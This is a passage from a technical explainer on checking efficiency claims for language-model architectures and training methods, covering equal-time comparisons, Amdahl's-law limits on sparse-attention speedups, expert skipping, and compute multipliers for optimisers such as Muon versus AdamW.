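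The two models are also unequal in one kind of parameter. SDM learns the initial contents of its memory during training, and Cabannes and colleagues leave these numbers out of the parameter count. The 8-billion-parameter model has about 8 billion of them. Like the lookup tables described earlier, they add almost no arithmetic, but they store knowledge. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, starting with an empty memory reduced average benchmark accuracy from 38.5% to 37.3%, slightly below Gated DeltaNet's 37.9%. On tests of recall from long texts, SDM still scored 28.0 with an empty memory, compared with 20.1 for Gated DeltaNet. The larger state therefore explains much of the improvement in recall, but the improvement on ordinary benchmarks depends on the uncounted parameters.

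### Matching running time

To match training time, researchers optimize each model's speed, then train both for the same number of hours on the same hardware. They also need to set the learning rate schedule to fit that length of run. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce results from an image model in which a short schedule gave better accuracy early on but a clearly worse final result. Comparing models at several training durations is safer than choosing one.

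Another option is to set a target loss and measure how long each model takes to reach it. Nunley (2026), in *Attention as Frustrated Synchronization*, did this for an attention layer based on the physics of coupled oscillators. With equal parameters and passes through the data, the new model had a lower loss than a transformer at every size. At about a million parameters and 30 passes through a set of Wikipedia text, it reached 1.605 bits per character and the transformer 1.626, but each training step took three to four times as long. It was slower to reach the transformer's loss at 1 and 2 million parameters, taking 1.23 and 1.56 times as long, but faster at 4 and 8 million, taking 0.70 times as long. These models are tiny and read single characters, so the result may not carry over to normal language models.

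A common objection to comparing architectures at equal running time is that it merely favours the design with the best kernels, usually the transformer. Dehghani and colleagues add that seemingly fast methods attract more users and therefore more optimisation, so a field can get stuck with a design that is not the best.

The objection is partly right, but its force varies from case to case:

- Better software would help the Kolmogorov–Arnold model a great deal. Automatic compilation halved the time for its feed-forward block, although the block still took 4.6 times as long as an ordinary one. Without compilation, it was 5.5 times as slow on an NVIDIA GPU, so Apple's software was not the only cause. Alves and Vicente think that a competitive version would need a hand-written kernel. Even if such a kernel made the polynomials free, the matrix products would still take as long as in the ordinary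 model, so the best possible result is equal speed.
- For SPS, Monea and colleagues measured more training time than the FLOPs predicted and attributed the excess to their kernels. Kim later ran SPS and Sequential with the same kernel and found that SPS took 1.75 times as long per step, slightly less than its FLOP ratio of 1.83. This supports their explanation, but it also means that better kernels are unlikely to remove the main cost, which is the extra arithmetic.
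- For SDM, some of the delay comes from moving data that the design has to move. A better kernel might hide part of this traffic behind other work.

Someone who has to train a model next month should compare running times with the existing kernels, because slow software delays training just as slow hardware does. A researcher deciding whether a better kernel is worth writing for a design needs an estimate of how fast the design could become. The roofline limit provides one, and a profile of the model shows which operations are furthest from that limit.

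Reporting results at equal FLOPs beside those at equal time also helps. If a new design wins at equal FLOPs but loses at equal time, better kernels might let it win at equal time too. If it loses on both, it would need higher utilisation than the baseline to win at equal time. That is possible in decode, where most of the chip's arithmetic units are idle, but much harder in training, where a large transformer's matrix products already use the chip well.

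## Testing savings claimed for sparse and linear-time models

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Papers on sparse attention and on linear-time designs such as state-space models often report large speedups, but many of these figures cover only the attention operation. To judge how much faster a whole model will run, a reader can check, in this order, which part of the model the figure covers, what text length was used, which implementation was the baseline, and whether the model still performs as well.

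### The bound on total speedup

Suppose attention takes a share a of the running time and a new method makes it s times as fast. The rest of the model takes as long as before, so:

speedup of the whole model = 1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

This is Amdahl's law. Even if attention took no time at all, the speedup could not exceed 1 ÷ (1 − a).

The share depends heavily on text length. In the 8-billion-parameter model that Hu trained, attention does about 13% of the arithmetic at 8,192 tokens and 70% at 131,072, counting only the comparisons the model needs. If the running time divides up in the same way, the whole model speeds up as follows:

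| Speedup of attention | Whole model, 8,192 tokens | Whole model, 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.07 | 1.54 |
| 10 times | 1.13 | 2.70 |
| 28 times | 1.14 | 3.08 |
| Attention takes no time | 1.15 | 3.33 |

At the shorter length, improving attention can gain at most 15%. At the longer length, a tenfold improvement is worthwhile, but increasing it to 28-fold adds little. Profiling the running model gives a better value for *a* than counting FLOPs, because attention may run at a different utilisation from the large matrix products.

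Readers can also use the formula to work out attention's share of the original running time from a reported speedup. If a change to attention alone made a whole model three times as fast, attention must have taken at least two thirds of that time. For a short text, a share that large would suggest a slow baseline.

### One method, three percentages

A saving can also look larger or smaller depending on what it is a percentage of. Park, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Funnel of Thoughts*, studied a common way to improve accuracy, in which a model attempts a problem 32 times and the most frequent answer is used. Their method checks the attempts after about 6,000, 10,000 and 14,000 tokens. It saves the answers of finished attempts, then stops about a third of the unfinished ones, those with the most signs of hesitation, such as "Wait" and "perhaps".

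Across six models and 600 mathematics problems, the same pruning removed 48.7% of the attention FLOPs, 28.8% of the whole model's FLOPs and 23.0% of the tokens. The attention figure is the largest because the method cuts off the longest attempts, where attention uses the most FLOPs. The three figures are consistent if attention accounted for about 23% of the model's FLOPs before pruning. In a model whose FLOPs grow only linearly with length, the saving would be close to the 23.0% reduction in tokens.

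None of the three is a saving in time. In a separate live test, Park and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition problems, using one A100. Attention FLOPs fell by 56.1%, tokens by 33.9% and running time by 37.6%. The fall in running time was closer to the fall in tokens than to the fall in attention FLOPs, as one would expect when decoding is memory-bound.

### Text length and the baseline

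*Stochastic Attention* (Jin and Sui, 2026) reports a 28-fold speedup, one of the largest. The method shuffles the tokens at random, applies sliding-window attention with a window of 256, then restores the original order. Each token can therefore attend to a few tokens from anywhere earlier in the text, and a new shuffle in every layer spreads information further.

The 28-fold speedup is for the forward and backward passes of attention alone, which fell from 1,477 milliseconds to 52.8 with 32,768 tokens on an A100. At 2,048 tokens, the speedup was only 1.5-fold. In Hu's model, attention would account for about 36% of the arithmetic at 32,768 tokens, so a 28-fold speedup in attention would make the whole model about 1.5 times as fast.

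The baseline matters too. Jin and Sui give the dimensions of their test (16 texts, each with 16 heads of size 64), which is enough to work out how fast full attention ran:

forward pass: 4 × 16 × 16 × 64 × 32,768² ÷ 2 = 3.5 × 10^13 FLOPs

forward and backward, with the backward pass at 2.5 times the forward: 1.23 × 10^14 FLOPs

rate: 1.23 × 10^14 ÷ 1.477 seconds = 83 trillion FLOP/s

The full-attention baseline ran at 27% of the A100's 16-bit peak. It was the same program as the new method, with the window set to the length of the text, and it used FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates kernels for unusual attention patterns. A full-attention kernel running at half the chip's peak would take 0.79 seconds, which would reduce the speedup from 28 times to 15 times. The speedup would still be large and keep growing with text length, but anyone planning to use the method would need to start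 from the lower figure.

*LoGo* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer in which every token attends to a window of 128 tokens, and a learned gate lets some tokens, typically half, also attend to the whole text. At 64,000 tokens, its Triton kernel for this full attention was 1.99 times as fast as one of two baselines, a Triton kernel that applies full attention to every token. The LoGo kernel did half the work in about half the time, so it had almost no overhead.

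LoGo's kernel was faster than FlashAttention written in CUDA, NVIDIA's own programming language, only when few tokens used full attention. Someone who already trains with the CUDA kernel would therefore probably gain no speed at LoGo's usual setting, though a CUDA version of LoGo might close the gap. The Triton comparison is a better test of the idea because both kernels use the same language, but it is a worse guide to what a user would gain today.

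The saving also shrinks during generation. When a server decodes several requests together, LoGo skips full attention in a layer only if none of the requests needs it for its current token. If each request needs it half the time, independently of the others, a batch of eight can skip it on one step in 256. Pan and colleagues point out that a specialised decoding kernel could compute full attention only for the requests that need it. The KV cache stays as large as in an ordinary transformer.

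### Skipped work that saves no time

A method can do less arithmetic without running any faster, because chips multiply matrices in tiles and a kernel can skip a tile only if the computation uses none of its entries.

If a sparse method keeps 1% of all query–key pairs, scattered at random, it needs about 164 of the 16,384 pairs in a 128 × 128 tile. Almost no tile is empty, so the kernel does all the arithmetic of full attention and then discards 99% of it. If the needed pairs are next to each other, most tiles are empty and the kernel can skip them. This is why Jin and Sui physically rearrange the tokens before they apply the window.

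Scattered data is also slow to read. Each memory access fetches a block of neighbouring bytes, so a kernel that reads small pieces from many places uses only part of what it fetches.

#### Skipping experts

Mixture-of-experts models have the same problem with tiles. *MoEMB* (Cui, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) adapts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to turn text, images and video into vectors for search. The model has 256 experts per layer and normally uses eight for each token. The paper tests letting some tokens skip these experts. The kernel processes each expert's tokens in tiles of at least 128 rows and pads any that are not full.

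| Tokens in the batch | Expert work skipped | Average tokens per expert | Tiles per expert | Speed compared with no skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 52.9% | 128, falling to about 60 | 1, unchanged | 0.91 times |
| 8,192 | 69.6% | 256, falling to about 78 | 2, falling to 1 | 1.11 times |

In the smaller batch, skipping more than half of the expert work made the model slower, because every expert still needed one tile and the model also had to run the gates that decide what to skip. In the larger batch, each expert needed one tile fewer, so the model ran faster, but the gain was small for skipping 70% of the work. Reports of a speedup from skipping experts should therefore include the batch size and text length.

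Cui and colleagues also show how a slow baseline inflates a speedup. They reduced the average number of experts per token from 8 to 1.1, which cut the model's FLOPs by 34%, and measured throughput on one H200 with three implementations:

| Implementation | Queries per second, 8 experts | Queries per second, 1.1 experts | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop that runs one expert at a time | 6.7 | 16.8 | 2.5 times |
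| Grouped kernel | 38.1 | 44.3 | 1.16 times |
| SonicMoE, a faster grouped kernel | 53.6 | 66.4 | 1.24 times |

Removing 34% of the FLOPs should make a compute-bound model at most 1.52 times as fast. The loop exceeds that limit because skipping experts also removes much of its overhead for launching kernels. Yet even after its 2.5-fold speedup, the loop is less than half as fast as the grouped kernel with no skipping. Readers can see this gap in a table of absolute throughput, but not in a table of speedups. Some earlier papers on skipping experts used loops like this one.

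#### Dropping tokens

Dropping whole tokens reduces running time more easily, provided the program shortens the sequence. Cui and colleagues removed 75% of the image tokens partway through the model, which cut FLOPs by about 30%. When they only masked these tokens, leaving the matrices the same size, throughput fell from 45.7 to 44.0 queries per second. When they packed the remaining tokens into a shorter sequence, throughput rose to 54.9.

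The rule for choosing tokens can also force the use of a slower kernel. Many methods keep the tokens that receive the most attention, but FlashAttention never writes the attention scores to memory, so these methods cannot use it in its normal form. *Stability Implies Redundancy* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) ranks tokens by how much a layer's attention block changes their vectors, which can be measured with any kernel. Its method, DASH, usually drops two thirds of the prompt's tokens after the first 40% of the layers. Based on FLOPs, this should make prefill 1.83 times as fast at 16,384 tokens. On a set of long-text tasks, the paper reports speedups of 1.52 times with a basic attention kernel and 1.74 times with FlashAttention.

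#### A design built around blocks

DeepSeek's *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) avoids scattered memory access by selecting whole blocks of 64 consecutive tokens. Query heads that share keys and values must also use the same blocks, so the chip reads each block once for all of them. Every token also attends to the latest 512 tokens and to short summaries of the rest of the text.

DeepSeek's researchers measured speedups of 9.0 times for the forward pass of attention and 6.0 times for the backward pass, using texts of 64,000 tokens on A100 chips. For decoding, they calculated a speedup of 11.6 times from memory traffic. At 65,536 tokens, the model reads 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent tokens to generate each new token, a total of 5,632 entries instead of 65,536.

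These figures are also for attention alone. The timed baseline was a Triton version of FlashAttention-2, so the caution about LoGo's baseline applies here. Weighted by the work in each pass, the speedups of 9.0 and 6.0 times combine to about 6.6 times. Attention would account for about 53% of the arithmetic in Hu's model at this length, so training as a whole would be about 1.8 times as fast.

The speedup in decoding depends on the batch size. At a context of 65,536 tokens, LLaMA-3 8B has 16 GB of weights and 8.6 GB of cache per request. For one request, reading 11.6 times less cache would make a step about 1.5 times as fast. For seven requests, which nearly fill an 80 GB chip, the cache makes up 79% of the memory traffic, and a step would be 3.6 times as fast. The full cache must still stay in memory, so the method does not allow a larger batch.

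### Whether quality holds at the same length

Researchers often measure speed on long texts and quality on short ones. Jin and Sui trained models with about 360 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 75.8 with shuffled windows alone and 51.3 with full attention. Combining shuffled and ordinary windows gave a perplexity of 52.0 and the best average accuracy on other tests.

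But the combined version takes about twice as long as shuffled windows alone. Jin and Sui's timings imply that at 2,048 tokens, the length at which they showed that the model works, its attention would take about 10.8 milliseconds, longer than the 8.0 for full attention. At 32,768 tokens it would be about 14 times as fast as their baseline, but they did not train models at that length.

They also put shuffled windows into Qwen3-8B without retraining it. With a 128-token window, the model averaged 70.9 on seven benchmarks, against 71.5 with full attention. This is weak evidence about long texts, because an ordinary 128-token window did as well as full attention on several of the benchmarks. Most of the texts in those benchmarks must be short or easy to handle with nearby words.

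The evidence for LoGo is stronger on long texts. Pan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, extended them to long texts and tested how well they could find facts in 64,000 tokens. LoGo scored 52.5, full attention 42.8, and a model with sliding windows in half of its layers 44.9. The sliding-window model does about as much attention arithmetic as LoGo, but it can use the fastest existing kernels and needs a smaller cache. The case for LoGo therefore depends more on better recall for a given amount of attention arithmetic than on speed.

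DASH speeds up prefill but lowers accuracy. On the tasks where it made prefill 1.74 times as fast, the average score fell from 48.9 to 46.8. On a second benchmark, LooGLE, the score fell from 22.7 to 19.9, a loss of 12%, for a speedup of 1.71 times. A fair comparison would include a smaller model that runs at the same speed without dropping any tokens.

Funnel of Thoughts prunes attempts with almost no effect on accuracy. Pruning and full voting were both right or both wrong in 3,580 of 3,600 combinations of model and problem. Of the other 20, only pruning was right in 12 and only full voting in 8. Most of these problems were fairly easy, but accuracy was also unchanged, at 75.0%, on the two hardest sets.

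The baseline is the weaker part of the claim, since few developers need to run all 32 attempts on every problem. Park and colleagues also tested an existing method that adjusts the number of attempts to each problem's difficulty. It matched the accuracy of full voting and saved 69.4% of the whole model's FLOPs, compared with 28.8% for their own method. On the hardest problems, it saved 54.4%, compared with 44.0%. Their method can still be better when a user is waiting, because it runs all attempts in parallel and shortens the slowest ones.

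### What developers of large models chose

Developers who deploy models have to consider the whole system, including training, serving and software maintenance. They have not settled on one answer.

Many of these models combine sparse or linear-time layers with full-attention layers. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma 2 alternate sliding-window layers with full-attention layers. The Qwen3.5 model that Cui and colleagues adapted has 30 layers of Gated DeltaNet and 10 of full attention. Moonshot AI tested the same three-to-one ratio of linear to full-attention layers in *Kimi Linear* (2025) and reported a KV cache up to 75% smaller and up to six times the decoding throughput with a million tokens of context.

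The bound shows why such a mixture appeals to developers of long-context models but offers little for short texts. If three quarters of the layers stop comparing tokens with the whole text, and their replacements take negligible time, attention becomes four times as fast. Hu's model would then run 2.1 times as fast overall at 131,072 tokens and 1.11 times as fast at 8,192. The remaining full-attention layers, which designers keep for exact recall, limit the gain.

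The Chinese developer MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its large model MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, but used full attention in every layer of M2, released in October 2025. In a post explaining the decision, MiniMax's team wrote that hybrids of the two had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, but that larger hybrids showed clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning.

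MiniMax's team also found that the software for linear attention was not ready. Linear attention was often limited by memory traffic, even in training. Serving it would have required solving three more problems: storing the state in low precision without losing accuracy, reusing the stored results of earlier prompts, and making speculative decoding work. Full attention already has good solutions to all three. Small quality tests can miss weaknesses like the one MiniMax found, which appeared only in larger models and on harder tasks.

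DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp model, released in September 2025, keeps attention but makes it sparse. A lightweight scoring step compares each token with all earlier ones, and the main attention then runs on only 2,048 of them. The number of scoring comparisons still grows with the square of the text length, but each one takes much less computation. DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half with the release. Prices also reflect business decisions, but unlike a kernel timing, they have to cover the cost of the whole service.

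These choices differ partly because the developers serve different uses. A model that reads whole code repositories spends much more of its time on attention than one that answers short questions. In *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of 63 papers, Singh (2026) still considers full attention a strong default for many deployments, provided it uses FlashAttention and lets several query heads share keys and values.

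### Comparing speedups across papers

It is tempting to collect published speedups in one table and pick the largest. Singh compiled such a table, and its main value is in showing why this doesn't work. Some of its entries are:

| Method | Reported speedup | Compared with | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linformer | 1.5 times | Standard attention | V100, 512 tokens |
| Performer | Up to 2 times | Reformer, another efficient design | Not stated in the table |
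| FlashAttention-2 | About 2 times | FlashAttention | A100, 8,000 tokens |
| FlashAttention-3 | 1.5 to 2 times | FlashAttention-2 | H100, 8,000 tokens |
| Focus | 2 times | Full attention with FlashAttention | H100 |
| DashAttention | Up to 3.3 times | FlashAttention-3 | GH200, decoding, very sparse |
| Hyena | 5 times | Dense attention | 8,000 tokens |

The baselines differ in almost every row. Hyena, which replaces attention with long convolutions, is five times as fast as ordinary attention at 8,000 tokens but only twice as fast as FlashAttention. The results also vary with sequence length. Focus, which sorts tokens into groups and limits long-range attention to tokens in the same group, has a listed speedup of 2 times in one test and 8.6 times with a million tokens. Some figures cover a whole model and others a single kernel.

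Baselines also improve. If FlashAttention-2 is twice as fast as the original and FlashAttention-3 is at least 1.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2, a method that once beat the original by a factor of 2.5 could now be slower than full attention with FlashAttention-3. Multiplying these figures gives only a rough estimate, because the tests used different chips and the competing method might benefit from the same improvements. Someone choosing between methods should time them again with current kernels.

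Singh adds that such tables probably overstate the typical gain, because researchers are more likely to publish methods that beat their baselines. Singh worked alone on the survey and did not keep records of how the papers were selected, so nobody can check whether the 63 papers are representative. The individual speedups are easier to check because each comes from a named paper.

A table like this is useful for deciding which methods to test, but not for ranking them.

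## Checking a claim of reduced training compute

Papers on new training methods often claim a saving in compute instead of a speedup, for example that a method reaches the same loss with half the compute. To calculate this, researchers choose a target loss, find how much compute each method needs to reach it, and divide:

compute multiplier = compute the baseline needs ÷ compute the new method needs

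A method that needs half the training compute of another has a compute multiplier of 2. "Compute" can mean FLOPs, training tokens or hours, and the same pair of methods may have a different multiplier for each.

### From loss curves to a multiplier

Many of these claims concern optimisers. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, scales the update to each parameter separately. A newer optimiser, Muon, treats the update to a weight matrix as a whole and evens out its strength in different directions. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, trained models with 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters using each optimiser, then fitted a curve to the results:

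AdamW: loss = 2.608 × C^(−0.054)

Muon: loss = 2.506 × C^(−0.052)

C is the training compute, apparently in units of 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs (one day at 10^15 FLOP/s). Solving each equation for C gives the compute needed to reach a given loss. For AdamW, that compute is (2.608 ÷ loss)^(1/0.054).

| Target loss | Compute with AdamW | Compute with Muon | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 2.3 |
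| 2.6 | 1.06 | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| 2.4 | 4.66 | 2.30 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 136 | 76 | 1.8 |

The multiplier falls as the target loss gets lower, because AdamW's curve is slightly steeper. The experiments seem to cover losses from about 2.8 to 2.4, so the last row is an extrapolation. Liu and colleagues report that Muon needs about 52% of AdamW's FLOPs, a multiplier of 1.9.

At equal compute, Muon's loss is about 4% lower than AdamW's. This small gap corresponds to a large compute multiplier because the loss curves are flat. On AdamW's curve, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 20% more compute.

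A 1% gap can be worth much more if the loss is approaching a floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, use a floor of 1.9 and find that the rest of a transformer's loss falls as compute to the power −0.093. If two methods share this curve shape, then:

multiplier = ((baseline's loss − 1.9) ÷ (new method's loss − 1.9))^(1/0.093)

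Here are three cases in which the baseline's loss is 1% higher at equal compute:

| New method's loss | Baseline's loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.030 | 1.3 |
| 2.40 | 2.424 | 1.7 |
| 2.10 | 2.121 | 2.9 |

The floor depends on the text and the tokenizer, so these values are only an illustration. In the same way, small errors in the measured loss lead to larger errors in the compute estimate. At a loss of 2.4 on this curve, a difference of 0.003 corresponds to 7% of the compute.

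If the baseline levels off above the target, it never reaches it and the multiplier is infinite. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to reach one level of image classification performance, warns that similar comparisons sometimes give extremely large numbers with little meaning. A sensible target is one that both methods have reached.

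### An under-tuned baseline

The simplest way to get a large multiplier is to compare with a badly tuned baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned every optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change improved the loss by more than 0.003. They then used the results to predict good settings for the largest model.

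The speedup is the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's final loss, divided by the number of tokens the other optimiser used. The AdamW number is estimated from a curve fitted to AdamW's loss at each model size.

| Optimiser | Speedup claimed in earlier papers | Speedup measured by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 times | Not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |
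| MARS | 2 times | Less than 1.2 times on average |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 times | Less than 1.2 times on average |
| Muon | 2 times | About 1.3 times up to 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1 times at 1.2 billion |
| Soap | 1.4 times | About 1.3 times up to 0.5 billion parameters, 1.1 times at 1.2 billion |

No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, which uses a peak learning rate of 0.0006 for a model of about 100 million parameters. Raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as had been claimed for most of the new optimisers. In one search, the best learning rate was 0.008, about thirteen times the GPT-3 value. The speedup claimed for Soap was closest to the new measurement, and Soap's developers had tuned their baseline separately.

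Two optimisers can need different settings, so giving them the same ones doesn't make a comparison fair. For example, the best weight decay (a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at each update) was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup did not improve benchmark scores. After 193 billion tokens, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.15 and the one trained with Muon 66.98. Wen and colleagues also fitted curves that predict a slightly higher loss for Muon than for AdamW at 7 billion parameters, with about 20 training tokens per parameter. That prediction is based on 16 runs with much smaller models.

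Liu and colleagues searched a grid of settings for AdamW and reused the best ones for Muon, so poor tuning does not fully explain Muon's original result. *Muon* (2025), a separate study that also carried settings over from AdamW, found that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's FLOPs, with a slightly larger saving in larger models. For models up to about a billion parameters, Wen and colleagues' lower estimate of the saving is more convincing, because they tuned both optimisers more thoroughly and at several ratios of text to model size.

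Even careful benchmarks can disagree. Another 2025 study, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked MARS above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning with 100,000 or fewer.

### Unfinished learning-rate schedules

A model usually reaches its best loss only after its learning rate has decayed, so a baseline looks worse than it should if researchers measure it partway through training. Suppose a new method and a baseline both train for 100,000 steps, and the new method takes eight hours while the baseline takes ten. After eight hours the baseline has completed 80,000 steps, but its learning rate hasn't finished decaying. A baseline run planned for 80,000 steps from the start might have matched the new method.

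Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this mistake in several papers on efficient training. They retested six methods with two older kinds of language model, BERT and T5:

- Layer stacking trains a shallow model first, then copies its layers to make a deeper one.
- Layer dropping skips some layers at random during training.
- Selective backprop runs the backward pass only on the examples with the highest loss.
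- RHO loss chooses examples that the model still predicts badly but a small helper model predicts well.
- Lion and Sophia are optimisers.

Each method had a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours, and the learning rate finished decaying exactly when the budget ran out. To make times from different machines comparable, Kaddour and colleagues defined reference system time:

reference system time = number of training steps × time per step on one chosen machine

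If a step takes half a second on the reference machine, 100,000 steps count as 13.9 hours, wherever the training takes place. This lets researchers train on a shared cluster with mixed hardware, but the result still favours methods that suit the reference machine. That machine had an RTX 3090 graphics card for BERT and an A100 for T5.

The table gives average scores on GLUE, a set of language tests, for BERT and on a test of following instructions for T5.

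| Method | BERT, 6 hours | BERT, 24 hours | T5, 6 hours | T5, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 | 78.3 | 34.2 | 39.5 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 | 79.4 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 | 78.6 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 | 77.9 | not tested | not tested |
| RHO loss | 75.7 | 77.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Lion | 62.0 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 33.7 |
| Sophia | 73.9 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 34.1 |

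Layer stacking clearly helped T5 in the six-hour runs, but the gain had disappeared by 24 hours. With BERT, its lead over the baseline at 24 hours was about the size of the baseline's variation between runs. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that no method improved on the baseline's test scores with a 24-hour budget.

The results for Lion and Sophia are probably too pessimistic. Lion's BERT scores at six hours varied enormously between runs, which suggests unstable training, and Wen and colleagues later found that Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW. The models were also all small and trained for at most a day, though the argument about schedules applies at any size.

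Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimisers cross, sometimes more than once, as the learning rate decayed. Losses taken partway through one long run are therefore unreliable points for a baseline's compute curve. Each point should come from a separate run that completed its learning-rate schedule.

### Gains that depend on scale

Muon's measured advantage shrank as models grew, but the advantage of some other methods increases with scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the multiplier as a function of compute instead of a single number. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that many language models used before 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Given the transformer's exponent of 0.093, these ratios imply an exponent of about 0.067 for the LSTM. When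 exponents differ this much, the multiplier keeps growing with compute.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from published results that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold reduction at small scale, even after adding other papers' estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs. When they extrapolated their curves to a typical large budget in 2023, about 10^22 FLOPs, the total rose to 3,360-fold. Most of that reduction came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and some came from the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found.

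The estimate extrapolates far beyond the models tested, which had at most 29 million parameters for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs, so a small error in either exponent would change the total considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that better settings might improve the LSTM, since few researchers have studied how to scale one. The earlier study also considered changes in exponents and found their effect negligible, but it relied on a statistical fit to models that differed in many ways. A direct comparison is better evidence that the gap grows, but not better evidence of how large it becomes.

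*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a constant multiplier is the wrong model but suggests another reason for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they had more and more compute and were looking for such methods. If so, researchers with a fixed budget might have found methods that help small models more.

The choice of baseline affects the trend as well as the size of the gain. Mixture-of-experts transformers trained on compute budgets that grow as they have historically seem to become about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but they stay about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer throughout.

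Gains from different methods also overlap. The separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but combining the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A developer who already uses several such methods should expect a smaller gain from another one than its paper reports.

### Time and costs outside the main run

A method may need fewer steps or FLOPs without saving time. In *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020), Li, Wallace and colleagues made an early case for reporting wall-clock time, arguing that FLOPs don't account for parallelism and that step counts don't account for the extra computation larger models and batches need. They trained on several kinds of hardware but timed every model on a single V100 chip, averaging over 100 steps. This is almost the same method as reference system time.

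Larger models generally reached a given loss in less wall-clock time because they needed far fewer steps. But the largest translation model took longer than the next largest to reach the same quality, even though it learned more per step.

#### The optimiser's own running time

Muon's update includes several rounds of matrix multiplication. For a d × d weight matrix, the usual five rounds take about 30 × d FLOPs per parameter at each update. Training takes 6 FLOPs per parameter for each token, so:

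Muon's arithmetic ÷ training arithmetic ≈ 5 × d ÷ tokens per update

With a width of 4,096 and 4 million tokens per update, this is 0.5%. It matters much more when a small model trains on small batches. For example, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, that processed only 4,096 tokens per update.

On equal amounts of text, Muon's loss, averaged over the run, was 3% to 4.5% lower than AdamW's. In equal time, AdamW's loss was better by 3% to 7%. The optimiser took 56% to 63% of the training time with Muon and about 9% with AdamW. Muon's extra arithmetic is only about 6% of the smaller model's training FLOPs and 15% of the larger one's, so neither a token count nor a FLOP count would have shown AdamW's advantage in equal time. Akhtar and colleagues used a basic version of Muon on one A100 and warn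 against applying their timings to larger models.

Estimates of Muon's overhead for large models have varied widely. *Dion* (2025), which proposes a rival optimiser, calculated that Muon could add about 278 days to the training of a model like Llama 3 405B. This figure is based on 24 seconds of extra work at each of a million updates, with much of that work duplicated across chips. By the formula above, the extra arithmetic Muon requires is only about 0.5% of the total.

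NVIDIA has since measured how much Muon slows training, using software that divides the work better. On Kimi K2, a very large mixture-of-experts model, each chip performed 1,051 trillion FLOP/s with AdamW and 1,080 trillion with Muon. But Muon's own arithmetic took up 51 trillion of the 1,080 trillion, leaving 1,029 trillion for the model, so training was about 2% slower even though the chips did more arithmetic per second. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B was about 4% slower with Muon.

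#### Tuning, data selection and teachers

Compute used before or alongside the main run often goes unreported. Including it gives a net multiplier:

net multiplier = all compute the baseline needs ÷ all compute the new method needs

Tuning can take more compute than the final run. Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 settings for each combination of optimiser and model, and trained with each setting for a fifth as long as the final run, so tuning took 4.6 times as much compute as the final run. Developers of large models save compute by tuning on small ones, but then they have to assume that the same settings will work well on the large ones.

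A method that is harder to tune also falls further short of its best result when few settings are tried. With one setting chosen at random from the 23, Muon's average loss was 13.7% higher than with its best setting, and AdamW's was 7.5% higher. With the best of ten random settings, both averages were within 0.7% of the loss at the best setting.

Choosing training examples takes compute too. RHO loss requires training a helper model, running that model over all the data, and running the main model on many examples that are then rejected. Kaddour and colleagues counted only the last of these toward the method's compute. In a separate test that ignored all selection compute, RHO loss reached a slightly lower loss than the baseline but a lower GLUE score. With selection time included, that run would have taken 5.3 times as long as the baseline. Filtering a dataset in advance can take much less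 compute per model, because many models can share the filtered data.

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger teacher. Li and colleagues avoided distillation when compressing their models, partly because it can add a lot of computation. For example, training a student with 1 billion parameters takes about 6 billion FLOPs per token, and running a teacher with 8 billion parameters on the same token adds another 16 billion. The total is 3.7 times the compute needed to train the student alone, not counting the teacher's own training.

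#### The cost of using the model

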